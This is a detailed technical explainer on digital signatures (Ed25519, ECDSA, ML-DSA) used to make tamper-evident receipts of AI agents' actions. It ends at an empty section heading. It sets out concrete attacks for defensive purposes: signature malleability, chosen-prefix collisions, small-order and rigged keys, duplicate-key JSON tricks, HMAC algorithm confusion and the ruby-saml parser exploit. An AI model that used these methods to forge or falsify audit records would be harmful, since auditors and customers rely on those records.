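An Ed25519 verifier checks whether one equation holds. It does not decrypt the signature or extract a digest from it. Popular accounts often describe a signature as a digest that the signer encrypts with the secret key and the verifier decrypts with the public key, which loosely fits RSA, an older scheme, but not Ed25519.

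### A version small enough to work by hand

The same scheme runs on small numbers. In this toy version, multiplication modulo 23 replaces the addition of points, and powers of g = 2 replace multiples of B. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

and then the list repeats, because 2^11 = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1. The number 11 therefore takes the place of L.

Let the secret number be s = 7. The public key is A = 2^7 = 13, the seventh entry in the list. The signer takes the nonce r = 4, which gives R = 2^4 = 16. Suppose that hashing R, A and the record with amount 100 gives the challenge k = 5. Then

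S = 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6 modulo 11

and the signature is (16, 6). The verifier checks whether 2^S = R × A^k modulo 23. The left side is 2^6 = 18. On the right, 13^5 leaves 4, and 16 × 4 = 64 leaves 18. The signature passes.

Suppose someone changes the amount to 900 but leaves the signature alone, and the altered record gives the challenge 8. The left side is still 18, because S has not changed. On the right, 13^8 leaves a remainder of 2, and 16 × 2 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. The two sides differ, so the check fails.

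The group is small enough to try every possible challenge against this signature:

| Challenge k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right side | 16 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

All eleven results are different, and only k = 5 gives 18. An altered record passes if its challenge is also 5, which should happen for about one record in 11. Of the 17,085 ways to change one byte of a7's record, roughly 1,550 would pass this toy verifier. Ed25519 follows the same steps with about 2^252 possible challenges.

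The small numbers also show why each signature needs a new nonce. One signature gives an observer one equation, 6 = r + 5s modulo 11, with two unknowns, and each of the eleven values of s has an r that fits. The value of R determines which pair is correct, but in the full-size scheme finding r from R means solving the discrete logarithm problem. If the signer used r = 4 again for a genuine record with challenge 8, S would be 4 + 8 × 7 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11, and the observer would have a second equation, 5 = r + 8s. Subtracting it from the first removes r and leaves 8s = 1 modulo 11, which gives the observer the secret number, s = 7.

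Ed25519 avoids reusing a nonce for different records by computing the nonce, r, from the record and the secret prefix. Different records get different nonces, except with negligible probability. Signing the same record again produces the same r, k and S, so an observer learns nothing new. Because signing uses no fresh randomness, a faulty random number generator cannot cause a nonce to repeat.

### The same result for the real scheme

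Exactly one of the eleven challenges in the table passed. Ed25519 has too many challenges to list, but a short proof gives the same result. Let (R, S) be the signature on M, and let M′ be an altered record with challenge k′. The signature is unchanged, and the verifier uses the signer's real public key.

1. The original signature was valid, so SB = R + kA.
2. The altered record passes only if SB = R + k′A.
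3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (k′ − k)A = (0, 1), the zero point.
4. Since A = sB, this means that (k′ − k)·s·B is the zero point, which happens only if L divides (k′ − k)·s.
5. L is prime, so it must divide k′ − k or s. It cannot divide s. Key generation made s a multiple of 8, and L is odd, so s would have to be a multiple of 8L. But 8L is greater than 2^255, and s is smaller than that.
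6. L therefore divides k′ − k. Both challenges lie between 0 and L − 1, so they must be equal.

The altered record passes verification if and only if its challenge equals the original record's challenge modulo L. The argument so far is exact and requires no assumptions about the hash function or the difficulty of discrete logarithms. The remaining question is how often two different records have the same challenge modulo L.

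SHA-512 has 2^512 possible digests. Taking them modulo L assigns about 2^260 digests to each challenge, and the totals for any two challenges differ by at most one, so all challenges are almost equally likely. If the hash behaves like a random function, a given altered record has a chance of 1/L, or about 2^−252, of producing the original challenge. The record has 17,085 one-byte alterations, or about 2^14. The chance that any of them passes is at most the sum of their individual chances, about 2^14 × 2^−252 = 2^−238, or one in 4 × 10^71. This is far smaller than the chance that a hardware fault makes the verifier give a wrong answer.

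The estimate assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, but nobody has proved that SHA-512 scatters its outputs as evenly as a random choice would. SHA-512 is a fixed public procedure, so for a particular record and key it is already settled whether a passing alteration exists. Anyone with the public key can check every one-byte change to a particular signed record without relying on the estimate, by computing all 17,085 challenges and confirming that none of them equals k. This takes a laptop less than a second. Checking the 144 million two-byte changes is also feasible. Beyond a few bytes there are too many possible changes to check, so only the estimate is available.

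Changing one byte of the signature also makes verification fail. If the byte is in S, failure is certain. The new S differs from the old one by ±c × 256^j, where c is between 1 and 255 and j is the byte's position. L is a prime larger than 255, so it divides neither factor, and the left side of the equation becomes a different point while the right side does not change. If the byte is in R, about half of the altered strings do not decode to a point. The rest change both R and the challenge, and pass with a probability of about 2^−252. These results apply to the 64 decoded bytes, not to the text that encodes them in the file.

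### Why a matching record exists but nobody can find it

As with digests, different records must sometimes share a challenge, because there are only about 2^252 challenges. For a7's record, we can estimate how many bytes must change before a match is likely to exist. There are about 2^260 ways to change exactly 25 of the 67 bytes. If each has a 2^−252 chance of matching, about 340 should pass with the original signature. Nearly all would be gibberish and not JSON, but the signature equation would hold for them.

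The claim that an altered record must fail verification is therefore about the limits of computing power, and is false as a statement of logic. *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, says in its definitions that finding two inputs with the same output must be "computationally infeasible" for an approved hash function, which allows for such inputs to exist.

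The best known way to find an altered record that fits the old signature is to try altered records one after another, which takes about 2^252 attempts. The billion machines from the earlier estimate would need about 2 × 10^50 years. A forger would do better to attack the signing key, which takes 2^128 operations, and then use it to sign the altered record.

The size of an edit does not affect its chance of passing verification. An altered record has a 2^−252 chance of passing whether the forger flips the single bit that turns 100 into 900 or replaces the whole record. A small edit helps the forger only because a person reading the record may be less likely to notice it.

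### The avalanche effect

Explanations of tamper detection often give a different reason, which is that a small change to the input of a hash function changes the output completely. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. It is real, as two published digests from HAVAL, a hash function that Zheng, Pieprzyk and Seberry designed in 1992, show. The inputs are the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the same sentence with "cog" at the end:

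```
dog  b89c551cdfe2e06dbd4cea2be1bc7d557416c58ebb4d07cbc94e49f710c55be4
cog  60983bb8c8f49ad3bea29899b78cd741f4c96e911bbc272e5550a4f195a4077e
```

In ASCII, d is 01100100 and c is 01100011, so the edit flips three of the sentence's 344 bits. The digests differ in 120 of their 256 bits. Two digests picked at random would differ in 128 bits on average, and usually in between 112 and 144, so these two look unrelated.

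But the avalanche effect is not enough to make a hash function secure. HAVAL was designed so that a small change to the input would change much of the digest, yet in 2004 researchers published collisions, or different inputs with identical digests, for a version with a shorter digest and fewer rounds of mixing.

A deliberately bad hash function shows the difference more clearly. It cuts a record into 16-byte blocks, encrypts each block with AES, a standard cipher, under a key that everyone knows, and combines the results with exclusive-or, which compares them bit by bit. Changing one byte flips about half of the 128 output bits, so the avalanche effect is excellent. Yet swapping two blocks leaves the output the same. Because everyone has the key, anyone can also edit one block however they like, then run the cipher backwards to calculate another block that cancels the effect.

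A hash function can also have a poor avalanche effect and still resist collisions. Appending 256 zero bits to every SHA-256 digest produces an output whose second half never changes, yet finding two inputs with the same output is exactly as hard as before.

The proof for Ed25519 depends only on whether k′ equals k, so a challenge that differs from the old one in a single bit fails just as one that differs in 120 bits does. The record is protected because nobody can find an altered version with the same challenge. The avalanche effect helps with that in a limited way, because with a good hash function a near miss gives a forger no clue about what to try next. If similar records had similar challenges, a forger could keep the edits that brought the challenge closer to the target and discard the others.

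### How ECDSA and ML-DSA reject the altered record

Farley permits two other signature schemes in his agent receipts. Each has its own verification equation, but both use the record only as input to a hash.

ECDSA is an older elliptic-curve scheme, and NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 186-5, Digital Signature Standard* (2023) lists it with RSA and EdDSA as one of three techniques for US government use. On the common curve P-256, the signer has a secret number a and a public point Q = aG, where G is a fixed point whose multiples repeat after N steps, and N is about 2^256. To sign, the software hashes the record with SHA-256 to get a number e and picks a one-time secret j. It then computes u, the x-coordinate of jG modulo N, and v = (e + u·a)/j mod N. The signature is (u, v). The verifier hashes the record it received, computes the point (e/v)G +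 (u/v)Q and accepts if the point's x-coordinate, modulo N, is u. If the record is unchanged, this point is jG and the check passes. A changed digest e′ moves the point by ((e′ − e)/v)G, away from jG. Essentially one other digest value would also pass, because a point and its mirror image have the same x-coordinate, but nobody can work out that value without the secret a. The signing key takes 32 bytes, the public key 64 (or 33 in compressed form) and the signature 64. Because ECDSA hashes the record without adding a value like R, a signature on one record would also verify for any other record with the same SHA-256 digest.

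ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of a different mathematical problem, recovering small secret numbers from linear equations that contain small errors. NIST describes ML-DSA as similar in structure to Schnorr's scheme. The signer hashes the record together with a digest of the public key to get a 64-byte value μ. It then picks a temporary list of small numbers y, multiplies it by a public matrix and rounds the result to get a commitment w, which serves the same purpose as R. The signer hashes μ with w to get a digest h, turns h into a challenge c, and computes the response z = y + c·s₁, where s₁ is part of the secret key. The signature contains h, z and a short hint that corrects rounding. The verifier rebuilds w from only the public key and the signature, so altering the record doesn't change w. It then hashes w with the μ of the record it received and compares the result with h. An altered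 record gives a different μ, so the two digests don't match.

NIST offers ML-DSA in three sizes, and Farley recommends the middle one, ML-DSA-65, in which h has 384 bits. The sizes below are in bytes, and the values in the last column again depend on the assumption that each hash behaves like a random function.

| Scheme | Signing key | Public key | Signature | Chance that a given altered record passes with the old signature |
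|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 32 | 64 | About 2^−252 |
| ECDSA, P-256 | 32 | 64 | 64 | About 2^−255 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 4,032 | 1,952 | 3,309 | About 2^−384 |

The last column shows that none of these schemes will miss an altered byte by chance. It does not rank the schemes by security, because all three probabilities are far too small to matter and attacking the key is easier.

By default, an ML-DSA signer mixes in fresh random bytes, so signing the same record twice gives two different signatures, both valid. A difference between ML-DSA signatures on identical records is therefore not evidence of tampering. With Ed25519, two different signatures from one key on the same record would mean that at least one did not come from the standard procedure.

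ML-DSA signatures are much larger than Ed25519 signatures. In an Acta receipt with a 139-byte payload, the signature grows from 128 hexadecimal digits to 6,618, and a million receipts need about 6.6 gigabytes for signatures alone. The reason to accept the larger size is that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and so break both Ed25519 and ECDSA. According to IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), nobody is believed to have such a machine yet, but whoever built one could forge signatures under any older public key that verifiers still trusted. This matters for audit records that a company must keep for decades. Farley allows one log to mix algorithms, so an operator can switch to ML-DSA for new receipts without signing the old ones again, though the old ones would still be only as hard to forge as Ed25519 signatures.

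## What the guarantee assumes about the hash, the scheme and the signer

The 2^−252 figure is the chance that an altered record passes verification with its old signature. A person who can overwrite the record can usually overwrite the signature too, and may have thousands of genuine signatures to study. Whether they can make a new signature that is valid for the record of 900 depends on the scheme, its hash function and how the signer made the key.

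### A game the forger should lose

Cryptographers define security against this attacker as a game. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, ranked the ways of attacking a signature scheme and the ways of breaking one. The usual game gives the attacker the strongest attack on their list and asks for only the weakest break:

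1. A referee generates a key pair, keeps the signing key and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages they like, and the referee signs each one. The attacker can study every signature before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature verifies and the referee never signed that message.

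The scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA) if nobody with realistic computing power can win with more than negligible probability. "Existential" means that a valid signature on any new message counts as a forgery, even if the message is random bytes that no accounting program would read as a payment. A scheme that prevents these nearly useless forgeries also prevents useful ones, such as a signature on a record of 900.

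Step 2 assumes that the signer will sign whatever a stranger sends. Few signers would, but Goldwasser and colleagues justify the assumption with the example of a notary, who signs more or less any document that people bring. A harness that logs an AI agent's actions is in a similar position, because it signs a description of whatever the agent does, and outsiders can influence the agent's actions. A customer can ask a7 for a particular payment with a particular memo, read the signed record and word the next request accordingly.

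Some early schemes were secure only if the attacker couldn't choose what the signer signed. In one that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979, the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and the signature on M is a square root of M modulo n. If n is 77, the attacker can pick 10, square it to get 100, which is 23 modulo 77, and ask for a signature on 23. The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 all have the square 23 modulo 77, and the signer can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the signer returns 45, the attacker adds it to 10 and gets 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77. That reveals the secret primes, so the attacker can sign anything. The attack works for two of the four roots, so a few requests are enough for a modulus of any size. But an attacker who only sees signatures on messages that other people chose would have to factor n to forge a signature on a given message.

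### What the proof for Ed25519 establishes

Ed25519 appeared in 2011 without a full security proof. *The Provable Security of Ed25519*, by Brendel, Cremers and colleagues, later gave the first detailed one. It shows that anyone who can win the forgery game can also solve the discrete logarithm problem, provided the hash behaves like a random function.

The proof treats the forger as a program that someone can stop and rewind. Suppose it produces a forgery with commitment R, challenge k₁ and response S₁. Rewind it to the moment before it received the challenge and supply a different one, k₂. If it succeeds again, it returns S₂ for the same R, and

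s = (S₁ − S₂) / (k₁ − k₂) mod L

The same subtraction exposed the toy signer's secret after a repeated nonce. We could therefore use a successful forger to compute the secret number s from the public key.

The proof also needs a way to answer the forger's signing requests without using s. The method is to pick k and S at random, compute R = SB − kA and define the hash of R, A and the message to be k. The forger cannot distinguish these signatures from real ones, so in this model seeing genuine signatures does not help it forge new ones.

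The proof gives a weaker numerical guarantee than its wording suggests. It turns a forger who always succeeds after Q hash computations into a program that finds discrete logarithms with a probability of only about 1/(2Q²). The best known attack on discrete logarithms, run for t steps, succeeds with a probability of about t²/2^252. With t close to Q, the program beats that attack only when Q is below about 2^62, so a forger who needs more computations than that would not contradict what cryptographers believe about discrete logarithms. The billion machines from the earlier estimate would do 2^62 hash computations in about five seconds. No known forgery takes anywhere near so little work, but the proof alone does not establish the estimate of 2^128. *Hardening Signature Schemes via Derive-then-Derandomize* (Bellare, Davis and Di, 2023) gives later proofs with tighter bounds that also account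 for how SHA-512 is built.

### A second valid signature on the same record

The forger needs a new message, so turning one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same record does not count as a forgery. Strong unforgeability (SUF-CMA) is a stricter property that rules this out too.

ECDSA does not have the stricter property. Its verifier checks only the x-coordinate of the point (e/v)G + (u/v)Q. Replacing v with N − v reverses the sign of both terms and gives the point's mirror image, which has the same x-coordinate. So if (u, v) is valid, so is (u, N − v). Textbooks usually write u, v and N as r, s and n, which makes the second signature (r, n − s). Anyone can compute it with one subtraction and no key. The record still shows a payment of 100, but the second half of its signature is different.

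Brendel and colleagues describe how this kind of change could cost money at Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange. A payment's recipient altered the signature before the transaction reached the public ledger, then claimed that the payment had failed. The sender looked for the exact signature, didn't find it and paid again. An agent log has the same weakness if its software identifies receipts by a digest of the whole file. Decoding the signature and encoding it again catches a different encoding of the same bytes, but it doesn't catch this change because the 64 bytes themselves are different. A format can solve the problem by accepting only the smaller of v and N − v.

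Ed25519 has its own version of the problem in verifiers that follow the original code. The equation uses S only as a multiplier of B, and LB is the zero point, so S + L works as well as S. Here are the S from the published signature on the letter r and the same number with L added:

```
085ac1e43e15996e458f3613d0f11d8c387b2eaeb4302aeeb00d291612bb0c00
f52db7415978abc61b2c2eb6aeebfca0387b2eaeb4302aeeb00d291612bb0c10
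```

A verifier that accepts any 256-bit S will accept 16 versions of almost every signature. The IETF's specification prevents this by requiring S to be less than L, and Brendel and colleagues prove that this check makes Ed25519 strongly unforgeable. The check does not stop the key's owner from signing the same record again with another nonce.

Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko (2020), in *Taming the many EdDSAs*, tested popular Ed25519 libraries on edge cases and found that most did not comply with the latest recommendations. A developer can test whether a library wrongly accepts an out-of-range S by adding L to the S of a valid signature and confirming that verification then fails.

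### Records prepared in pairs

A forger can also attack the hash function, and how hard that is depends on whether they were involved before the signing. Someone who finds a finished record in storage needs a second preimage, which is a different record with the same digest. Someone who helps write the record can look for a collision, which is any two records with the same digest, and then get the signer to sign one of them.

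Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages. With a 256-bit digest, finding a second preimage takes about 2^256 attempts, while finding a collision takes about 2^128, because a set of q records contains about q²/2 pairs and any pair could match.

Suppose a7's records include a free-text memo and the logger signs a digest of each record. In JCS order, the two versions that the attacker wants begin like this:

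```
{"agent":"a7","amount":100,"memo":"
{"agent":"a7","amount":900,"memo":"
```

1. The attacker searches for two memos of equal length that bring the hash function to the same internal state after these two beginnings.
2. The attacker asks a7 for a payment of 100 with the first memo. The logger adds the time and the tool, and signs the digest.
3. The attacker copies the time, the tool and the signature into the record of 900 with the second memo. Its digest is the same, so the signature is valid.

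The attacker does not need to predict the timestamp, because `t` and `tool` both come after `memo`. SHA-1 and SHA-256 process their input in blocks and carry only an internal state from one block to the next, so once two records reach the same state, identical endings give them identical digests. If the logger put a random value before the memo, the attacker would not know in advance how the records begin and could not prepare the pair.

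Chosen-prefix collisions, attacks that start from two chosen beginnings, ended the use of SHA-1 as a safe hash for signatures. SHA-1 dates from 1995 and has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 attempts. Researchers described a faster attack in 2004, but nobody produced a collision until 2017. Leurent and Peyrin reported the first chosen-prefix collision in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* in 2020. They had cut the work to about 2^63.4, roughly 100,000 times less than brute force. The computation ran for two months on 900 rented graphics cards and cost US$75,000, although they estimated a repeat would cost about US$45,000.

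Leurent and Peyrin used a SHA-1 collision against PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email in which people vouch for each other's keys by signing them. They made one key with a victim's name and another with the attacker's name and picture, such that the data a third party would sign for each had the same SHA-1 digest. A third party who signed the attacker's key would unknowingly have signed the key in the victim's name too. The colliding data looks random, so it would make a memo suspicious, and in a JSON record it would also have to be valid text. Such data is easier to hide in a picture file.

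NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and prohibited its use for digital signatures from the end of 2013. Leurent and Peyrin still found it in use in 2020, including as the default for certifying keys in an older branch of the PGP program GnuPG. Their attack does not help someone alter an old SHA-1 record they did not help write, because that requires a second preimage, which is a different record with the same hash as the original.

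Unlike SHA-1, SHA-256 has no published collision for the full function. In 2024 researchers produced one for a version cut from 64 steps to 31, but their methods do not extend to all 64. Finding a collision for full SHA-256 still takes about 2^128 attempts. SHA-1's history is nonetheless a reason to design formats that would survive a collision, since a practical way to move a signature between chosen documents came 16 years after the first SHA-1 attack.

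Ed25519 would remain secure against a hash collision attack by an outsider if it signed the full record. The challenge hash processes R before the record, and R depends on the signer's secret prefix. An outsider doesn't know R until the signature exists, so they cannot prepare two records that will give the same challenge. By then the signer has committed to one record, and the outsider needs the equivalent of a second preimage.

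Signing a digest computed beforehand gives up this protection. In Microsoft's lesson, Ed25519 receives only the SHA-256 digest of the receipt, so anyone who found two receipts with the same digest could move a signature from one to the other. ECDSA has the same weakness. Ed25519ph uses a longer digest, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^256 operations, but an outsider can still search for one in advance. According to Brendel and colleagues, the IETF recommends against this variant and keeps it only for older software. ML-DSA's first hash uses only public data, so an outsider could also search for a collision in advance, but its 512-bit output means that brute force would again take about 2^256 operations.

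Acta receipts sign the full payload, but their optional `payload_digest` reintroduces the risk of hash collisions for tool arguments. If an attacker found two sets of arguments with the same SHA-256 digest and persuaded the agent to use one, they could later present the other. Commitment mode prevents this for the fields it protects, because the issuer puts a random salt before the value in the hashed data and the attacker can't know the salt in advance.

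### Keys chosen to cheat

The definition of unforgeability assumes the key was generated honestly, so it doesn't cover attacks by the key's owner. The owner can sign false entries, which no signature scheme can prevent. The owner can also choose an unusual key that makes one signature valid for several records, unless the scheme is designed to prevent it.

In the toy group, the verifier checks whether 2^S = R × A^k modulo 23. In the simplest case, the signer publishes A = 1. Then A^k is 1 for every challenge k, so the check no longer depends on the record. The signature R = 18, S = 6 passes for a payment of 100, a payment of 900 or any other text, because 2^6 is 18 modulo 23.

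In Ed25519, the zero point (0, 1) has the same effect. Encoded as a public key, it is the byte 01 followed by 31 zero bytes. With that key, kA is always the zero point, so the check becomes SB = R. The signer can take S = 1 and R = B, and many verifiers will accept that signature on any record.

Seven other points cause similar trouble. The curve has 8L points, and eight of them, including (0, 1), become the zero point when multiplied by 8. These eight are called small-order points. The full Ed25519 check multiplies both sides of its equation by 8, so if the public key A is any of these points, it drops out of the equation. The shorter check omits that multiplication. Under it, if A has order 8, meaning that eight copies of it, and no fewer, add up to the zero point, the same signature passes for about one record in eight.

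Honest key generation never produces a small-order key, but an operator who publishes one can show an auditor a signed record of 100 and a customer a record of 900 with the same signature. Anyone can make signatures under a small-order key without knowing a secret, so an auditor who accepts the key has no evidence of who signed the records, and the operator can disown all of them.

To prevent this, the verifier computes 8A and rejects the key if the result is the zero point. Suppose the key passes and one signature still fits two records with challenges k and k′. Subtracting one full equation from the other gives 8(k − k′)A = (0, 1). Since 8A is not the zero point, it has order L, so L must divide k − k′. The signer must therefore find two records with the same challenge, which takes about 2^126 attempts by brute force. Cryptographers call a scheme with this property message-bound. Brendel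 and colleagues prove that Ed25519 is message-bound when the verifier rejects small-order points, as the widely used library LibSodium does.

Cinal and Sobolewski (2025), in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*, note that current standards allow keys and signatures with a small-order component and permit two versions of the verification equation. A dishonest signer can exploit the difference by adding a point T of order 8 to the usual R, computing the challenge from the new R and calculating S as normal. One version of the equation multiplies both sides by 8, which turns T into the zero point, so it accepts the signature. The other version omits this multiplication, so its two sides differ by T and it rejects the signature. A customer and an auditor could then reach opposite conclusions about the same receipt while both following approved procedures. A receipt format can avoid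 this dispute by specifying which equation to use.

With ECDSA the dishonest owner can use a key that looks entirely normal. The owner can work out the one other digest that passes with each ECDSA signature, and can even choose the key to make it fit. Let e₁ and e₂ be the digests of the records with 100 and 900. The owner picks j, takes u from the x-coordinate of jG as usual, and sets the secret key to

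a = −(e₁ + e₂) / (2u) mod N

With v = (e₁ − e₂)/(2j) mod N, the signature (u, v) is valid for both records. The verifier gets jG from the first and its mirror image from the second. The owner has to decide on both records, timestamps included, before publishing the key, so the trick doesn't work with a key that customers held before anyone planned the payment. Anyone who sees both records can put their digests into the formula and compute the secret key, which reveals the fraud.

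A related property, exclusive ownership, means that an attacker can't construct a second public key, rather than a second record, for which an existing signature verifies. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) describes how its absence affected Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. An owner could prove control of a site by placing a signed challenge on it. In an early version of the protocol, an attacker could take an RSA signature already on the site, construct a new key pair under which it verified, and obtain a certificate for the site.

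In ECDSA, the second key is easy to find. If P is the point that the verifier computes from a genuine signature, then Q′ = (v/u)P − (e′/u)G is a public key under which the same signature fits a record with digest e′. Someone who computes Q′ does not learn a matching secret key, so they cannot sign anything else with it, but they could still use it to claim a stranger's signature. In Ed25519 the public key is part of the challenge, so a new key also changes k. Brendel and colleagues prove that nobody can find a second key for an honest signer's signature, even with the original code. If a dishonest signer chooses both keys, the verifier again has to reject small-order points, because two small-order keys can share a signature.

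| Scheme | Can an outsider alter a valid signature? | Can a dishonest owner fit one signature to two records? | Can an outsider find a second key for an honest signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, original code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ed25519, IETF specification | No | Yes | No |
| Ed25519, LibSodium's checks | No | No | No |
| ECDSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dilithium, on which NIST based ML-DSA | No | No | No |

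"No" here means nobody can do it with realistic computing power. Cremers and colleagues also give a general repair for schemes that lack these properties. The signer hashes the record together with the public key, signs the digest and attaches the digest to the signature. With SHA-256, this adds 32 bytes to each signature. The repair relies on collision resistance, so it would not suit a format that must stay secure even if its hash function is broken.

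### Signatures that must outlast their algorithm

A large enough quantum computer could break Ed25519 and ECDSA with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Its owner would need only a7's public key, which every auditor has, to compute the secret number. In 2040, they could then sign a record that shows a payment of 900 on 1 December 2026. If auditors stop trusting the key, they can no longer rely on the genuine records it signed either. A stolen signing key creates the same problem.

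Governments have set dates for moving to other schemes. A NIST draft plan from November 2024 would disallow RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA signatures after 2035. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to move their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. Meeting these deadlines does not protect records that already carry an old signature, and a company that must keep a 2026 record for ten years will still need it in 2036.

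Some logging software for agents has already switched to ML-DSA. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source Python package by João André Gomes Marques that signs each agent action with ML-DSA-65 and works with five agent frameworks, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In Farley's Acta format, Ed25519 is the only algorithm that every verifier must support, so an issuer that moves to ML-DSA has to make sure its auditors' software can check the new receipts.

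Asqav also attaches an RFC 3161 timestamp to each signature. The software sends a digest to a timestamp authority, an independent service that adds the current time and signs the result. The authority never sees the record, but its signature is evidence that the digest existed by that time. If the digest covers both a record and its signature, the timestamp can show that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

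The timestamp is itself a signed statement, though, and can become forgeable too. If the authority uses RSA or ECDSA, a quantum computer could produce backdated timestamps as easily as backdated records. An archive therefore has to renew its timestamps while the old ones are still trustworthy:

1. On 1 December 2026 the operator signs a7's record with Ed25519, and an authority timestamps the record and signature using ECDSA.
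2. In 2030, before any quantum computer can break either scheme, the archive sends a digest of the record, the signature and the first timestamp to an authority that uses ML-DSA.
3. In 2040 someone builds a machine that can forge Ed25519 and ECDSA signatures.
4. In 2041 an auditor checks the ML-DSA timestamp, which shows that the whole package existed in 2030. At that time only the holder of the signing key could have made the Ed25519 signature, so the auditor can still rely on it.

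A forger in 2041 can make a record of 900 with a valid Ed25519 signature and a false ECDSA timestamp dated 2026, but cannot obtain an ML-DSA timestamp dated 2030. This protection works only if auditors know that the archive renewed its timestamps and reject old records that lack the newer one. The timestamp authority must also report the time honestly and keep its signing key secret. The archive must renew a record's timestamp before the old scheme is broken, because a timestamp added later could cover a forgery.

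A weakening hash function requires a different kind of renewal, because a new signature over an old SHA-256 digest would not help if someone could find another record with that digest. The archive has to hash the original record, its signature and its earlier timestamps with a stronger function, then get a timestamp on the new digest. The IETF standardised both kinds of renewal in 2007 in a format called Evidence Record Syntax. An archive that kept only the digests of a7's records could renew the signatures on its timestamps, but it could not replace the hash function.

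## What a verifier has to check

When the signature equation holds, it shows only that the signature matches a byte string and a public key. An auditor looking at a7's payment wants to know whether the operator signed this record of 100 with a key it was using at the time. The equation can't establish that if the auditor's software reads a different record from the one it checked, or takes the public key from a forger. Most of a verifier's steps are meant to prevent errors like these.

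### The steps in order

Farley's draft contains rules for most of these steps, spread over several sections.

1. Parse the file strictly. Reject invalid JSON, any object that uses a name twice, and any number too large to handle exactly. Otherwise two programs can read different records from one file.
2. Identify the format. An Acta envelope has exactly two members, `payload` and `signature`. Someone could add a third, such as `"decision":"deny"`, without disturbing the signature, and a careless program might read it.
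3. Check the algorithm against a list that the verifier's owner has chosen. This keeps out broken algorithms and algorithms that don't suit the key.
4. Get the public key from a source outside the record, which stops a forger from supplying their own.
5. Rebuild the signing input from the received payload, using the rules for the format found in step 2. An edit to the signed content now shows up as different bytes.
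6. Check that the numbers in the signature are in the permitted range, then test the equation. The range check rejects special values that can make the equation hold for any record.
7. Compare the issuer named in the payload with the owner of the key, so that one trusted issuer cannot sign in another's name.
8. Check that the key was valid when the issuer signed. This catches records made with a retired key, provided the signing time is reliable.
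9. Report the result of each step, the source of the key and anything left unchecked.

Step 3 matters because anyone can edit an envelope's `alg` value. Farley tells verifiers to use the algorithm named in each receipt, since one log may contain several. Suppose a verifier uses a general-purpose library that also accepts HMAC, which uses a shared key. A forger can change 100 to 900, set `alg` to HMAC and compute a tag using the bytes of the issuer's public key as the shared key. If the library passes that public key to its HMAC function, the tag it computes will match the forger's. Acta's list of algorithms doesn't include HMAC, but Farley leaves the list open, so a verifier needs its own list of accepted algorithms. It should also check that `alg` matches the type stored beside the key, and use an Ed25519 key only for Ed25519 signatures.

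### When two programs read one file differently

A forger can change what some programs read in a7's record by inserting 13 bytes:

```
{"agent":"a7","amount":900,"amount":100,"t":"2026-12-01T09:00:00Z","tool":"pay"}
```

The JSON standard advises against repeated names but does not forbid them. Many parsers, including the standard ones in Python and JavaScript, silently keep the last value. A verifier that uses one of them gets an amount of 100, rebuilds the original 67-byte signing input and accepts the old signature, so the forger needs no key. An accounting program whose parser keeps the first value reads 900 from the same file.

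JCS forbids repeated names, but a parser has usually reduced the data to one value per name before the canonicalizer receives it. The parser therefore has to reject any file with repeated names. It must compare names after decoding escapes, because `"\u0061mount"` is another way to write `"amount"`.

The application should also use only the values that the verifier checked. It can do this by parsing the signing input itself and never going back to the stored file. The signing input contains each name once and each number in a single form, so every correct parser gets the same record from it. In the earlier example, where an altered amount of 9007199254740993 passed verification, the application would read 9007199254740992, the number the issuer signed.

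A similar disagreement between parsers let attackers log in as other people. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is a standard for the signed XML documents that a company's login server sends to a website to identify a user. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes two flaws in ruby-saml, a library that websites use to check these documents. Each document contains an assertion, which names the user, and a signed block, which holds a digest of the assertion. A verifier has to check the signature on the block and then check that the digest matches the assertion.

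The library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, and combined their results. An attacker could add a second signature element that only Nokogiri found. The two checks then compared these values:

| Check | From Nokogiri | From REXML | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Genuine signed block from a real login | Genuine signature on that block | Match |
| Digest | False assertion naming another user | Digest that the attacker computed | Match |

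Both checks passed, but the genuine signature covered a different digest from the one in the second row. The attacker needed only one valid signature made with the login server's key, and an ordinary user could take such a signature from their own login.

GitHub was considering ruby-saml for its own site when one of its researchers and ahacker1, an outside participant in its bug bounty programme, each noticed that the library used two parsers. By November 2024 both had working exploits. The first flaw involved the handling of document type declarations (GitLab, *CVE-2025-25291*, 2025), and the second involved XML namespaces (GitLab, *CVE-2025-25292*, 2025). Fixed versions, listed as 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 in OSV's *CVE-2025-25291*, came out on 12 March 2025.

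The first fix kept both parsers so existing software would keep working. GitHub points out that the library would have been secure even with two parsers if it had taken the digest from the signed block it had already extracted and verified. Auditors who use Acta's `payload_digest` should likewise take the digest from the verified payload, then compare it with the stored tool arguments.

### A key that arrives with the record

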